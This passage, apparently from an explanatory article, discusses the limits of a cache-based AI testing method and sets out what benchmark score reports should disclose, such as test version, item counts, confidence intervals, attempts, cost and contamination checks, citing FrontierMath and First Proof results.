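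The translation step is also unproven. If a model scored badly, testers would have to find out whether it lacked the ability or the translation had garbled the question. Companies with closed models would have to load the files themselves, because their public services accept text, not caches. The method doesn't suit agents, because their later inputs depend on what they do. Nobody could read the published questions to check for mistakes, which would have been a serious drawback for FrontierMath.

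### What a score report should disclose

Even with these methods, a reader needs to know how the tester obtained a score in order to judge it. OpenAI and Epoch published different results for o3 on FrontierMath, and Epoch could only list possible reasons. OpenAI might have used a better scaffold or more computing power, or it might have run a different set of problems, since one version of the benchmark had 180 problems and another had 290.

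A report should give the test's version and number of items. GPT-6 Astra's 97.6% matches 40 correct answers on the 41 private problems in the revised Tier 4, with a 95% interval from about 87% to nearly 100%. Claude Fable 5's 87.8% matches 36 correct answers. Even if Astra solved every problem that Fable did and four more, that lead could be due to chance.

The report should also say who ran the test, which tools and instructions the model had, how many tokens it could use, and whether a person helped. It should give the number of attempts and how the tester chose among them. OpenAI notes that its published scores are "the maximum at any effort", meaning it tried several settings and reported the best. The report should also count technical failures, since they can look like wrong answers.

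A test score should be reported with the cost of achieving it. In First Proof's October test, a system that made heavier use of GPT-6 Astra solved nine problems for $1,888, while Astra alone solved seven for $36. First Proof published the problems, both human and AI solutions, the referees' reports, the source code and the system logs, so readers can check the grading as well as the total.

For contamination, the developer should give the model's training cutoff, describe how it searched for test items and reworded copies, and say how large a leak the search could have missed. It should also say whether it trained the model on similar tasks. If the developer funded the test or has seen some of the questions, it should report separate scores for the questions it has and hasn't seen, as Epoch did for Tier 4.
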